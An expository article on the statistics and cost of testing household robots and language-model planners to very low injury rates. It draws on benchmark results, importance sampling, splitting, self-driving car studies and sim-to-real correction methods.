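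The tester can estimate *u* from a log of ordinary use with a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The estimate is the number of kinds of situation that appear exactly once in the log, divided by the total number of entries. If 10 kinds appear once each in 10,000 logged tasks, the chance that the next task brings a new kind is about 0.1%. The estimate depends on how finely the tester sorts situations into kinds, for example on whether a toddler with wet hands counts as a new kind.

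LBJ-Bench shows how much a missing category can matter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 caused no harm in the three categories of heat contact, collisions and falls, and electrical hazards. These contain 45 scenes, or 135 episodes with the rewritten instructions. On a suite with only these categories, the model would have had a perfect score and, counting every episode as independent, an upper bound of 2.2% on its harm rate. In the poisoning scenes, where the task is typically to put medicine or a cleaning product beside food or within reach of a baby, it caused harm in 56 of 75 episodes.

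Chang and colleagues were unusually systematic in choosing hazards. They started with 57 subtypes from British housing guidance, international safety guides and surveys about home insurance and accidents, and kept 17. They dropped those that a robot arm can't cause, such as storms, and those that the simulator can't represent. The simulator's objects are rigid and have no temperature or contents, which rules out gas leaks, chemical burns and clothes catching fire. The researchers also excluded falls on stairs or level floors because these concern the building. Excluding falls is reasonable for an arm fixed to a table, but a household robot that moves around could easily trip someone.

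The hazards missing from a simulated safety suite are not a random sample of all hazards. A robot's developers probably use similar simulators, so the situations missing from the test may also be missing from the robot's training. It is therefore risky to assume that the robot is about as safe in untested situations as in tested ones.

### The 0% harm rates on RoboRisk's physical robot

The *LEASH* paper reports a 0% harm rate on a physical robot for four planners, which are language models that choose the robot's actions step by step. The planners were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All four ran with LEASH, a safety layer in which a second, faster model reviews the task, each proposed action, and each release or pour before it happens.

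Each planner did the 13 physical tasks once. Thirteen trials without harm put the harm rate below 21% at 95% confidence. A planner that causes harm in a tenth of such tasks would get through all 13 without harm about a quarter of the time.

The 5.6% bound from pooling the four planners' 52 clean runs is misleading. It applies to the planners' average rate rather than the rate of any one planner, and it holds only if the four attempts at each task are independent. All four planners used the same safety policy, reviewing model and 13 tasks. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the bound remains near 21%.

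The simulated results confirm that an observed harm rate of 0% doesn't mean the true rate is zero. With LEASH in simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in 4 of 276 runs and Gemini 4 Argon in 16. At its simulated rate of 5.8%, Gemini would have had a 46% chance of causing no harm in the physical robot's trials. GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in its 276 simulated runs. This gives an upper bound on its harm rate of 1.1% if every run is independent, 3.2% if only the 92 tasks are, and 15% if only the 19 families are.

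The planners avoided harm on the physical robot, but they carried out the whole instruction in only four of the 13 tasks. In two of those they carried a cup of milk around a phone or a power strip, and in the other two they put an apple in a basket while ignoring a malicious note. In seven others, the correct response was to refuse or stop. The last two tasks required moving a cleaver around a hand or passing someone a knife, and none of the four planners completed either. The record therefore contains almost no evidence about how safely these robots handle blades near people. For a claim about harm in tasks the robot completes, four harm-free trials would give an upper bound of 53% on the harm rate.

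The physical test is good evidence that LEASH reduces harm, though very weak evidence about how much harm remains. Without LEASH, the same four planners caused harm in 12 of their 52 runs. If the runs were independent and LEASH had no effect, a split as lopsided as 12 to 0 would occur about once in 8,000 tests. The result is more impressive because the paper counts potential harm as harm, so carrying a knife over someone's hand is a failure even if nothing happens.

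### The cost of three million episodes

Three million independent episodes without harm would bound the harm rate at one in a million tasks. At 12 tasks an hour, that is 12 injuries per million hours, roughly the injury rate of US workers. The example claim needs 12 times as many episodes. The cost of running them depends mainly on what controls the robot.

The cheapest controllers to simulate are ordinary programs, such as the skills that Bai and colleagues tested. A simulated episode took a median of 70 seconds, with four simulators sharing one graphics card. At that rate, three million episodes would take 6.7 years on one simulator, or about two and a half days on 250 cards. If each card rents for $2 an hour, the episodes would cost about $29,000.

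A language-model planner is far more expensive to simulate. In the *LEASH* experiments, a simulated run with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol took 249 seconds on average and would cost an estimated $0.79 at the models' list prices.

| Controller | Time per episode | Time for 3 million with 1,000 simulators | Cost of 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | 70 seconds | 2.4 days | $29,000 (graphics cards) |
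| Language-model planner with LEASH | 249 seconds | 8.7 days | $2.4 million (model use) |

The reviewing model accounts for less than 1% of the planner's time, so leaving it out of the test would save almost no time. The time measured for the planner may be too high, because the researchers used subscription software that added its own delays.

Learned controllers such as π0.5, which produce arm movements directly, should fall between these two. *LEASH* cites an NVIDIA measurement in which each call to GPT-6 Astra took about 285 times as long as a call to π0.5. The difference per episode is smaller because direct controllers need more calls. LBJ-Bench allows a planner 20 calls and a direct controller 520 steps. If both used their full allowance, with one call per step, the planner would spend about 11 times as long on computation. A faster simulator would help the direct controller much more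 than the planner, because language model calls take up most of the planner's time.

For a company about to sell 100,000 robots, $2.4 million is $24 a robot. The 36 million episodes needed for the example claim would cost about $28 million, or $285 a robot. That is expensive for a test, but a company could afford it, and the price of running a given model tends to fall.

### Butler and Finelli on faster testing

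*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, questions whether testing can ever support such low rates. It considers a flight-control system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. In a life test, which runs copies of the system under real conditions until they fail, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence would take about three times as long.

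Butler and Finelli then asked whether faster testing would help. A program that handles *K* inputs per hour receives *Kt* inputs in a mission of *t* hours. If its permitted probability of failure per mission is *P*, the permitted probability per input is about *P*/(*Kt*), so a tester has to try about *Kt*/*P* inputs before the first failure. If each input takes a time *R* to test, the expected length of the test is

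*D* = *RKt* / *P*.

With *R* fixed at a tenth of a second, the result depends on how often the system gets an input in use.

| Inputs in use | Expected time to the first failure in the test |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A tester can therefore test a system to very low failure rates if it rarely has to act but can be exercised quickly. Butler and Finelli doubted that this would help with real-time control. Flight software handles at least ten inputs a second, and the tester can't change that. Slower systems usually do more work for each input, so *R* rises as *K* falls. The tester also has to check whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it.

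For a household robot, it is reasonable to treat a whole task as one input. At 12 tasks an hour, a real task takes five minutes, and a simulated one with a language-model planner takes a little over four. The 36 million tasks would therefore take one simulator 284 years and one real robot, working day and night, 342 years, so simulation with such a planner hardly speeds up the test. Its advantage is that a thousand simulators are cheaper and safer than a thousand robots. Butler and Finelli, by contrast, assumed that a tester could rarely afford more than ten copies of a complete system.

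Testers can also test the parts separately and multiply their failure rates, provided the safety layer catches the planner's harmful proposals as reliably as it caught those in its own test. Suppose a planner proposes something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and a safety layer misses 1 in 1,000 harmful proposals. Multiplying gives one harm in a million tasks, and a tester could check each factor with a few thousand trials. If the planner's proposals are harder to catch than the test proposals, that result is too low. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to multiplying failure rates for systems that run several versions of a program and take a vote. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

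LEASH's planner and reviewing model use the same safety policy and camera images, so if glare hides a child's hand, both may miss it. To show that such shared failures occur in fewer than one in a million tasks, the tester has to run the whole system about three million times. The shortcut therefore doesn't reduce the number of trials unless there is another reason to believe the failures are independent.

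### Recognising harm and writing new scenarios

A person or program also has to judge whether each episode was harmful. For RoboRisk, a program checked the state of the simulation, but a person reviewed every run and made the final decision, because the researchers couldn't define every hazard in advance. At one minute each, reviewing three million episodes would take 50,000 hours, or 25 people working full-time for a year.

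LBJ-Bench relies on an automatic judge, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 98 of 100 sampled episodes. The other two were borderline, such as a wine bottle sticking out a few millimetres over the edge of a cabinet. This agreement is very good for comparing models whose harm rates are 20% or 60%, but it may not be enough for a test that allows no harms. Even if people disagreed with the judge on only one episode in 1,000, they would dispute 3,000 episodes out of three million, and any of those could decide the result.

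Small errors in the simulation can also create harm or hide it. With the simulator's default friction, a bottle on its side rolled 26 centimetres and six of LBJ-Bench's scenes ended in harm while the robot did nothing. The judge originally checked for contact only at the end of each control step, so it could miss a closing door that hit a victim and bounced away. Chang and colleagues fixed both problems, but only after someone noticed them. The judge still checks only for dangerous arrangements, such as a tissue box on a lit burner, because nothing in the simulator can burn.

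Most simulators don't measure damage, according to Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) in *OOPSIEVERSE*. Their software gives the robot and every object a health score, which starts at 100 and falls whenever force, temperature or contact with liquid exceeds a threshold. They used it to test GR00T, a robot-control model from NVIDIA, on opening a microwave door. The model opened the door in 92% of attempts, which is all an ordinary benchmark would have reported, but did so without damage in only 4%.

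The damage scores are approximations, and users must set each object's thresholds by hand. The software can measure heat and liquid damage in only one of the two simulators that Balaji and colleagues used, since the other doesn't model them. The software tracks damage to objects but not injuries to people. A tester of the household robot would need a similar model of the human body, with thresholds for burns, cuts and crushed fingers for both adults and toddlers.

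Writing scenarios is getting easier. The RoboRisk researchers had OpenAI's coding agent Codex generate the simulated scenes, though people then inspected every one. Simulating the environment with a language model is even faster, but it can be less accurate. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolEmu, a test of software agents in which GPT-4 simulated the tools that the agents used. This cut the work from about eight hours to 15 minutes, but human reviewers accepted only 69% of the failures it found as real risks.

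A program could also generate a new random scene for every episode, varying the room, the objects, the people and the instructions. This would solve the problem of repeats, because each scene would be drawn independently from those the program can produce. Three million episodes without harm would then bound the robot's harm rate in those generated scenes at one in a million. But if the program never puts a wet floor or a sleeping dog in the robot's way, such untested situations still limit how low the bound for real homes can go. Testers would also have to show that the scenes are realistic and come up about as often as they do in real homes.

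Three million runs of RoboRisk's 92 simulated tasks would cost $2.4 million, and the bound on the harm rate could still be 3.2% if repeats of a task always end the same way. Running a thousand new tasks once each would cost about $800 in model use. If they were as varied as a thousand independent draws, no failures across all 1,092 tasks would lower the bound to 0.3%. The hard part would be thinking of a thousand realistic new ways for a robot to hurt someone, building a task around each, and making sure the simulator detects the harm.

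## Lowering the number by testing hazards directly

In nearly all of the 3 million hours needed to support the household robot's claim, no one would be near a hot pan or a knife. A tester can skip most of that time by staging the dangerous moments and separately measuring how often they occur in homes. This can replace millions of hours with a few thousand trials, but the result depends on a list of hazards and an estimate of how often each occurs.

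### The harm rate as a sum over hazards

If hazardous situation *i* comes up *f*ᵢ times per hour and ends in harm with probability *h*ᵢ, the robot's harm rate is

*λ* = *f*₁*h*₁ + *f*₂*h*₂ + … + *f*ₖ*h*ₖ + *r*,

where *r* is the rate of harm from hazards that nobody listed.

Suppose a robot's only hazard is a child reaching into its workspace, which happens once per 1,000 hours. To cause less than one injury per million hours, the robot has to injure the child in fewer than 1 in 1,000 reaches. Showing that at 95% confidence takes 2,995 failure-free trials. With a dummy arm and a minute per trial, one robot could finish in about 50 hours.

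This assumes that the tester knows the frequency exactly. An estimate could also be wrong, so the tester has to split the permitted 5% error, for example into 2.5% for the frequency and 2.5% for the trials. The number of trials then rises to about 3,690 if once per 1,000 hours is the upper bound of the estimate. If a log of 20,000 hours contains 20 reaches, the average is once per 1,000 hours, but the 97.5% upper bound is 1.54 per 1,000 hours, so the test needs about 5,700 trials.

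The saving is largest for hazards that are rare but often cause harm when they occur. If the child reached in once an hour, the robot could injure the child in at most one reach in a million to meet the same limit, and the tester would again need 3 million trials. The staged reaches also have to vary as real ones do, including fast hands, slow hands, and hands half hidden by a sleeve or a countertop. Repeating one identical reach 2,995 times would provide far less evidence.

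The remainder *r* is harder to deal with. The 2,995 trials leave no room for it, because the risk from the child's reach takes up the whole limit. Reserving half the limit for *r* doubles the trials to 5,990, which is still manageable. But the tester then has to show that unlisted hazards injure someone less than once per 2 million hours. Showing that through ordinary use alone would take 6 million hours, twice as long as the test this method was meant to replace. In practice, engineers have to argue from accident records and hazard analyses that *r* is small. A buyer should look for that argument, because a calculation that omits *r* assumes it is zero.

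### Twenty hazards

Now suppose the robot has 20 hazards, each occurring once per 1,000 hours. Together they occur once every 50 hours, so the claim allows harm in 1 of every 20,000 hazardous situations. About 60,000 clean trials are enough if the tester samples the hazards in proportion to their frequency, which here means 3,000 trials of each.

That bounds the total harm rate, but one hazard could still account for all of it, with harm in up to 1 of every 1,000 encounters. In a home where that hazard comes up 20 times as often as average, the robot would injure someone about once per 50,000 hours. To rule this out, the tester can require each hazard to stay within one twentieth of the limit. Each hazard then needs about 60,000 failure-free trials, or 1.2 million in total.

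Under the stricter plan, a robot ten times safer than the claim would average six harms in 1.2 million hazard trials, so it would pass only once in about 400 attempts. It would pass the 60,000-trial test 74% of the time. A tester who wants a guarantee for each hazard therefore has to let a robot pass despite some harms, which is possible when the trials use dummies, or reserve the extra trials for the hazards whose frequency varies most between homes.

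### Importance sampling

Simulation can use the same idea without a separate test for each hazard. Plain sampling draws tasks as often as they occur in homes and counts the harms. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, give its relative error as about 1/√(*Np*) for *N* runs and a harm rate *p*. Estimating a rate of one in a million to within 10% therefore takes 100 million runs, which would include about 100 harms. At the 79 cents a run estimated earlier for a language-model planner, they would cost $79 million. (A zero-failure bound needs only 3 million runs because it doesn't measure the rate.)

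Importance sampling draws dangerous tasks more often than they occur and gives each run a weight to correct for it. If a task *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in homes and *Q*(*x*) in the simulation, its weight is *w* = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). With *y* = 1 for a run that ends in harm and 0 for any other run, the estimate is

*p̂* = (*w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ) / *n*,

and its variance is

(E[*w*²*y*] − *p*²) / *n*,

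where E is the average over simulated runs. The estimate is right on average as long as the simulation can produce every task that might end in harm.

Suppose a toddler is present in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and the robot injures the toddler in 1 of every 1,000 of those, or one injury per million tasks. If a tester puts a toddler in half of the simulated tasks, each run with a toddler gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. E[*w*²*y*] is then 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.002², or 2 in a billion, and estimating the injury rate with a 10% error takes about 200,000 runs instead of 100 million.

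Ideally, we would simulate only the tasks that end in harm, but that requires knowing in advance which ones they are. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) improve the sampling as results come in and choose the disturbance at each step based on the system's current state. A run's weight is the product of its steps' weights, so it can become extreme. For example, if the sampling makes a dangerous disturbance 10% more likely at each of 100 steps, a run in which it occurs at every step has a weight of about 1/13,800.

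Weighting also changes the bound that a harm-free test gives. Suppose 6,000 runs, half of them with a toddler, produce no harm. If only tasks with a toddler can end in harm, the harm rate is below one in a million. Without that assumption, the bound is 1 in 1,000, because only 3,000 runs covered the other 99.9% of tasks. Plain sampling would have given a tighter bound of 1 in 2,000. Bootstrapping, the usual way to find the error of a weighted estimate, doesn't help here because every resample of harmless runs gives an estimate of exactly zero.

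### Splitting

Splitting, also called subset simulation, reaches a rare harm through a series of more common events. It needs a score for how close each run came to harm, such as the smallest gap between the robot's knife and a person's hand.

The tester starts with 1,000 simulated tasks and keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps between the knife and the hand. If the largest gap among those 100 is 20 centimetres, the first threshold is 20 centimetres. The tester then makes small random changes to the 100 tasks until there are 1,000 again, rejecting any change that takes the gap back above the threshold and keeping the rest in their natural proportions. The closest 100 of these set the next threshold, perhaps 12 centimetres, and the process repeats until the knife touches the hand. A tenth of the runs pass each level, so six levels correspond to a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

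*SCARCE* (2026), a paper on splitting methods, points out that the number of runs they need grows with the logarithm of the rarity. Going from a harm rate of one in a million to one in 10 million adds a seventh level, while plain sampling would need ten times as many runs as before. If the runs within each level were independent, estimating a rate of one in a million with a 10% error would take about 32,000 runs in total. The real number is higher because the new tasks are variations on a few survivors.

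### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to find likely near-collisions between aircraft fitted with a prototype collision-avoidance system. A search algorithm controls the system's surroundings in a simulator. After each step, the simulator returns how likely the surroundings were to behave that way and whether a failure has occurred, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes. The algorithm learns by trial and error to cause failures through the most likely behavior of the surroundings.

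Searching for failures doesn't give a harm rate, because the failure it finds may be the only one or one of thousands. An explainer by Stanford AI Lab lists finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate goals. Delecki and colleagues warn that such searches tend to converge on a single failure. If the search finds nothing, the tester can't apply the rule of three to its runs either, because they were not independent draws from the robot's operating conditions.

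The method is still useful for a safety claim because it can add to the list of hazards. A search that controls the child, the lighting and the pan may find a combination that no engineer thought of, and each hazard added to the list makes *r* smaller.

### Faster tests of self-driving cars

An early test of a commercial system used both splitting and importance sampling. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, ran OpenPilot, a highway driver-assistance system, in simulated traffic modelled on recordings of real drivers. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth as many simulations as plain sampling would have needed.

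OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million real miles by then. At the estimated rate, it would have failed about 8,000 times over that distance, yet Norden and colleagues mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents. The human drivers who supervise the system may have prevented most of the failures, or the simulated traffic may have been harsher than real traffic. In either case, the method does speed up measurement, but only of the failure rate in simulation.

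Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and their colleagues published the best-known result in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the cars around the vehicle under test to drive normally most of the time but dangerously at well-chosen moments, then weighted each crash by how likely the dangerous behaviour is in real traffic. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, says the training left out long stretches when other road users behave as expected and kept moments such as a driver running a red light.

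On a simulated two-lane highway, the vehicle under test crashed in about 1 of every 300 runs of 400 metres, compared with 1 in 6.3 million in normal traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, a reduction of about 2,100 times. Feng and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The same precision took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for each in normal traffic.

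Most convincingly, Feng and colleagues also simulated about 234 million runs in normal traffic, and the weighted crash rates agreed with the rates from those runs, both overall and for each type of crash. Few others could afford this check. For a robot with a language-model planner, it would cost about $185 million at 79 cents a run. The agreement also covers only what the simulation varied, mainly traffic and road layout, so if the car crashes mostly in fog, both methods would miss it.

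### Faster tests of robots

Recent work on robots has mostly measured task failures, which are much more common than injuries. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, tested a simulated four-legged robot walking over bumps and dips. A small neural network, trained on the robot's earlier failures, chose terrain likely to make the robot fail. Based on about 120,000 weighted runs, the estimated failure rate was 3.6 in 10,000 for the original controller and 1.5 in 10,000 for an improved one. At least 681 of the original controller's runs failed, compared with about 43 expected under plain sampling.

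These rates treat all 10,000 terrain shapes in the simulation as equally likely, so they don't apply to any particular building or garden. He and colleagues also used the same network to choose training data, to decide when the robot should switch to a specialist controller, and to pick the test terrain. If the network wrongly rates some terrain as harmless, the robot practises on it less, the specialist doesn't take over there, and the test seldom includes it. When the network picks the test terrain, 1% of the choices are still random, so the test can find such a failure. But that step alone could multiply the run's weight by 100.

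He and colleagues also tried the method on a physical arm that puts a banana on a plate. In 50 weighted trials, the estimated failure rate was 11% for the original controller, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%, and 4% for the improved one. The weights were so uneven that, by the standard measure, the 50 trials were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones. The interval is still about as narrow as 140 plain trials would give, because the sampling favoured layouts where the arm fails. But an interval that depends on a few heavily weighted trials may be too narrow.

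*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) concentrates tests near the boundary between success and failure. A scripted controller first did 20,000 simulated pick-and-place runs, split equally between two robot arms and spread evenly over conditions such as friction, weight and clutter. Another 10,000 runs with one of the arms focused on conditions in which it had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. Kim used the results to map where the success rate falls to 50%. Kim's equation for that boundary gives a friction coefficient of 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object, though the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier one.

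A tester could use the map to decide which objects to test in hazard trials, but it doesn't give a harm rate, because Kim doesn't weight the runs by how often each condition occurs in use. The arm also hit something it shouldn't have in about a tenth of its 20,000 runs, so collisions were far from rare.

RoboGate also has a 68-scenario exam that allows no collisions. A version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 model that Kim had trained further completed the exam without a collision, which bounds its collision rate below 4.3%, but it also missed the object every time. The same version had succeeded in 98% of attempts in another simulator. Kim attributes the gap to differences between the simulators, although the objects and layouts also differed. Faster sampling would have made either success rate more precise, but it would not have shown which one applies to a real robot.

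None of these robot results comes close to the household robot's claimed rate of one injury per 12 million tasks. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), a paper on adaptive importance sampling for engineering problems, demonstrates accurate estimates down to about 1 in 100,000, still 120 times the claimed rate. Feng and colleagues reached a comparable rate using a large collection of driving data and a simulator that needed little enough computation for hundreds of millions of runs.

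### How often hazards occur

Every method that produces a rate requires knowing how often each situation occurs in real use. According to Delecki and colleagues, that frequency typically comes from real-world data or expert knowledge. Norden and colleagues call modelling normal traffic a challenging open problem even though they had recordings of real highways, and far fewer recordings exist of toddlers in kitchens with robots.

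As with a claim stated per hazardous situation, an error in the hazard's frequency carries over directly to the harm rate, and no number of simulated runs would reveal it. Logging ordinary use can reduce this error. A hundred sightings of a hazard give its frequency to within about 20%, which takes 100,000 hours if the hazard comes up once per 1,000 hours. That is a thirtieth of the 3 million hours, and the log is useful even if nobody gets hurt. But the robot can log only the hazards it recognises, so the log omits the hands it fails to see, which are the most dangerous. The frequency may also change after the robot goes on sale, for example because children who discover that it always stops for them may start reaching in for fun.

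### Missed ways of failing

The 200,000-run test with toddlers was based on the assumption that only tasks with a toddler could end in harm. Suppose the robot also spills oil in tasks without a toddler, making an adult slip once in a million tasks. The true harm rate is then two per million. The test includes 100,000 runs without a toddler, and there is a 90% chance that nobody slips in any of them. In that case, the tester would report about one injury per million tasks, with an apparent error of 10%. In most of the remaining cases, one person slips, and because that run has a weight of about 2, the estimate jumps to 11 per million. The average over many such tests is correct, but nearly every individual test is wrong by a factor of two or more.

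*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that such a mistake can go undetected. In its example, a normally distributed disturbance causes a failure if it goes too far in either direction, but the tester samples around only one limit. If the sampled limit is at 4 standard deviations and the other is at 3, a test with 10,000 runs would give a failure rate of about 1 in 32,000, with an apparent error of 2%, when the true rate is 1 in 720.

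Splitting has the same weakness, since the score determines which runs survive. Kanjilal and Bect give an example with two ways of failing, one of which accounts for 99% of all failures. At first the score improves fastest toward the rarer one, so the samples go there, and a typical run of the method loses the common failure altogether and gives an estimate about 110 times too low. Over 10,000 repetitions with 500 samples per level, the average estimate was nearly perfect, but the typical error was a factor of about 78. If the score were based on the gap between the knife and a hand, splitting would favour cuts and discard the runs that lead to scalds.

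Kanjilal and Bect's remedy is to divide the possible conditions into regions and keep some samples in each. This cut the typical error to a factor of three when the regions separated the two ways of failing, but a worse division made no difference. A tester who doesn't know how the robot fails can't be sure of choosing a good division.

Arief and colleagues compute an upper bound instead of an estimate. They train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure, then measure the probability of that whole region. The guarantee requires that any condition more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This assumption seems plausible for a car that brakes too late, because a shorter gap only makes things worse. It is less plausible for a robot with cameras, which may stop for a hand right in front of it but miss one further away behind a pot.

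*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives a guarantee on the sampling error for a finite number of runs. This is useful, but it can't correct for hazards that the simulator leaves out, such as oil on the floor. A precaution that adds little work is to spend a good share of the runs on ordinary tasks, use several different scores, and check whether the estimates agree. A large disagreement shows that something is missing, but agreement doesn't rule that out.

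### Near misses and contact force as substitutes for harm

Near misses, such as a knife passing within five centimetres of a hand, happen more often than injuries, so a tester could count them instead. If the robot had 1,000 near misses for every injury, the tester could show that it injures people less than once per million hours by showing that near misses occur less than once per 1,000 hours, which takes 3,000 hours without a near miss. But the ratio is hard to measure. It can't be more precise than the injury rate, and measuring that rate to within 20% takes about 96 injuries. The ratio may also change with the next version of the robot.

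There seems to be little published evidence on whether near misses predict injuries from robots. Waymo's crash data can be used to check a related question, whether ordinary injuries predict serious ones. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have one crash with a serious injury or death for every 18 with any injury. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. In this case, estimating serious crashes from injury crashes would have made the cars look more dangerous than they were.

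The error could easily go the other way. If a developer trains a robot to keep 20 centimetres away from every hand it sees, near misses will become rare, and the remaining injuries will mostly involve hands it doesn't see. The near-miss rate would then fall much further than the injury rate.

Using near misses to guide splitting is safer than counting them in place of harm. Norden and colleagues suggest scores such as the smallest distance to another object or the shortest time to a collision. *SCARCE* stresses that the last level has to be the actual failure. The tester then still counts injuries at the end, so a poor score makes the estimate less reliable but doesn't change what it measures.

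Measuring contact force provides information even when no trial fails. A thousand contacts that all stayed below 20 newtons are better evidence of safety than a thousand that reached 75, though a test with an 80-newton limit would record no failures in either case. He et al. use 80 newtons as the limit for impacts on their legged robot's body and thighs, but they chose it to detect collisions with the terrain, not as a threshold for injuring people.

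A tester might also use the forces measured in ordinary contacts to estimate how often rare, harder ones occur. If 1 contact in 100 exceeds 40 newtons and 1 in 10,000 exceeds 60, extending the trend gives 1 in a million above 80. This works only if hard contacts have the same causes as gentle ones. If the gentle ones come from handing over cups and the hard ones from a failed brake, data on the handovers provide no information about brake failures. A single force limit also doesn't suit every contact, since a sharp knife can cut with far less than 80 newtons.

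## Adding simulated trials and earlier evidence to physical tests

A maker that can't run the household robot for 3 million hours usually has other evidence, such as results from millions of simulated tasks, the record of similar robots, or engineers' separate checks of a safety function. Statistical methods can combine this evidence with a short physical test. The combined result is only as reliable as the added evidence, and that reliability is hard to check when the harm is rare.

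### The limit on simulated evidence

Suppose a tester runs each task twice, once in simulation and once on the physical robot. If a task ends in real harm, it either ended in harm in simulation too or looked safe there. Therefore

real harm rate ≤ simulated harm rate + rate of missed harms,

where a missed harm is a task that is safe in simulation and harmful in reality.

Three million clean simulated runs put the simulated harm rate below one in a million. Bounding the harms that the simulator misses takes paired trials, which run the same case in simulation and on the physical robot. With 300 clean pairs, the rule of three puts the rate of missed harms below 1%, so the bound on the physical harm rate is the sum of the two, 1.0001%. Splitting the permitted error between the two bounds raises the total to about 1.2%. But 300 clean physical trials give a bound of 1% without any simulation,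 so the simulated runs have not lowered it.

Supporting the example claim of one injury per 12 million tasks would take about 36 million clean pairs, and a tester who had that many would not need the simulator.

The alternative is to assume that the simulator is accurate enough. The basic bounds of Vincent and colleagues require a simulator that matches the real robot exactly. They concede that no simulator quite does, so they also derive bounds that allow for a gap. Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that those bounds are valid only if the assumed gap is correct, and that assuming a larger gap to be cautious gives a weaker bound. If a tester assumes that the simulator misses harms in up to 1 in 10,000 tasks, no amount of simulation can bring the bound on the harm rate below 1 in 10,000.

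A simulator that predicts average performance well may still miss rare harms. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) evaluates a learned world model, which predicts what will happen from an initial observation and the robot's planned actions. For six robot policies with 90 sessions each, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. This is very useful for ranking policies, but it compares only six averages, so the correlation would be just as high if the simulated and real failures had occurred in different sessions. Even if the model's predictions matched the real outcomes in all 540 sessions, it could still miss a harm that occurs in 1 of every 180.

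The harms a simulator misses probably cluster where it is weakest, and contact is one of those places. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, cites a study which found that every current way of simulating contact sacrifices accuracy, robustness or efficiency. For example, simulated fingers can sink into the object they are holding. A household robot hurts people largely through contact, by hitting them or by losing its grip on something hot or sharp. According to Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, nobody yet has a rigorous way to turn a simulator's fidelity into a measured safety risk.

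Readers often can't rely on the physical trials either, because only 70 of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey give the number of trials behind a reported success rate.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Simulation is more helpful for measuring a robot's average performance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, which uses a few paired real and simulated trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. The underlying technique, prediction-powered inference, has also been used to classify galaxies from images, some labeled by people and the rest by a computer model.

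The tester draws a large number of test situations at random, simulates all of them, and picks some at random for physical trials as well. The estimate of the robot's average real score is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials.

In 60 paired trials from one experiment, the robot averaged 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, so the simulator was too pessimistic by 0.058. Adding that difference to the robot's average of 0.174 in 700 additional simulated trials gives a corrected estimate of about 0.23. Even a large simulator error doesn't harm the estimate if it is the same in every trial, but the correction is imprecise if the error varies.

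In the experiments, a robot arm had to put objects, mostly toy kitchen items, on a plate or in a box. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects, made a 3D model of each from a single image, and added more than 2,100 other models from an existing library. They gave partial credit for attempts that got only as far as a grasp. One of the two policies they tested had learned only from demonstrations with a tomato. The other was π0, a general robot-control model, which they had trained further on seven objects.

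| Policy | Correlation, real and simulated | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. With the easier positions, π0 nearly always succeeded, so its real scores hardly varied and the simulator's errors just added noise.

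For the tomato policy, SureSim reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that with physical trials alone would take about 80 trials instead of 60. Running more simulations would soon stop helping, because the paired trials limit how precise the correction can be. In a check with π0 and up to 50,000 simulated trials, SureSim came close to that limit within the first 5,000.

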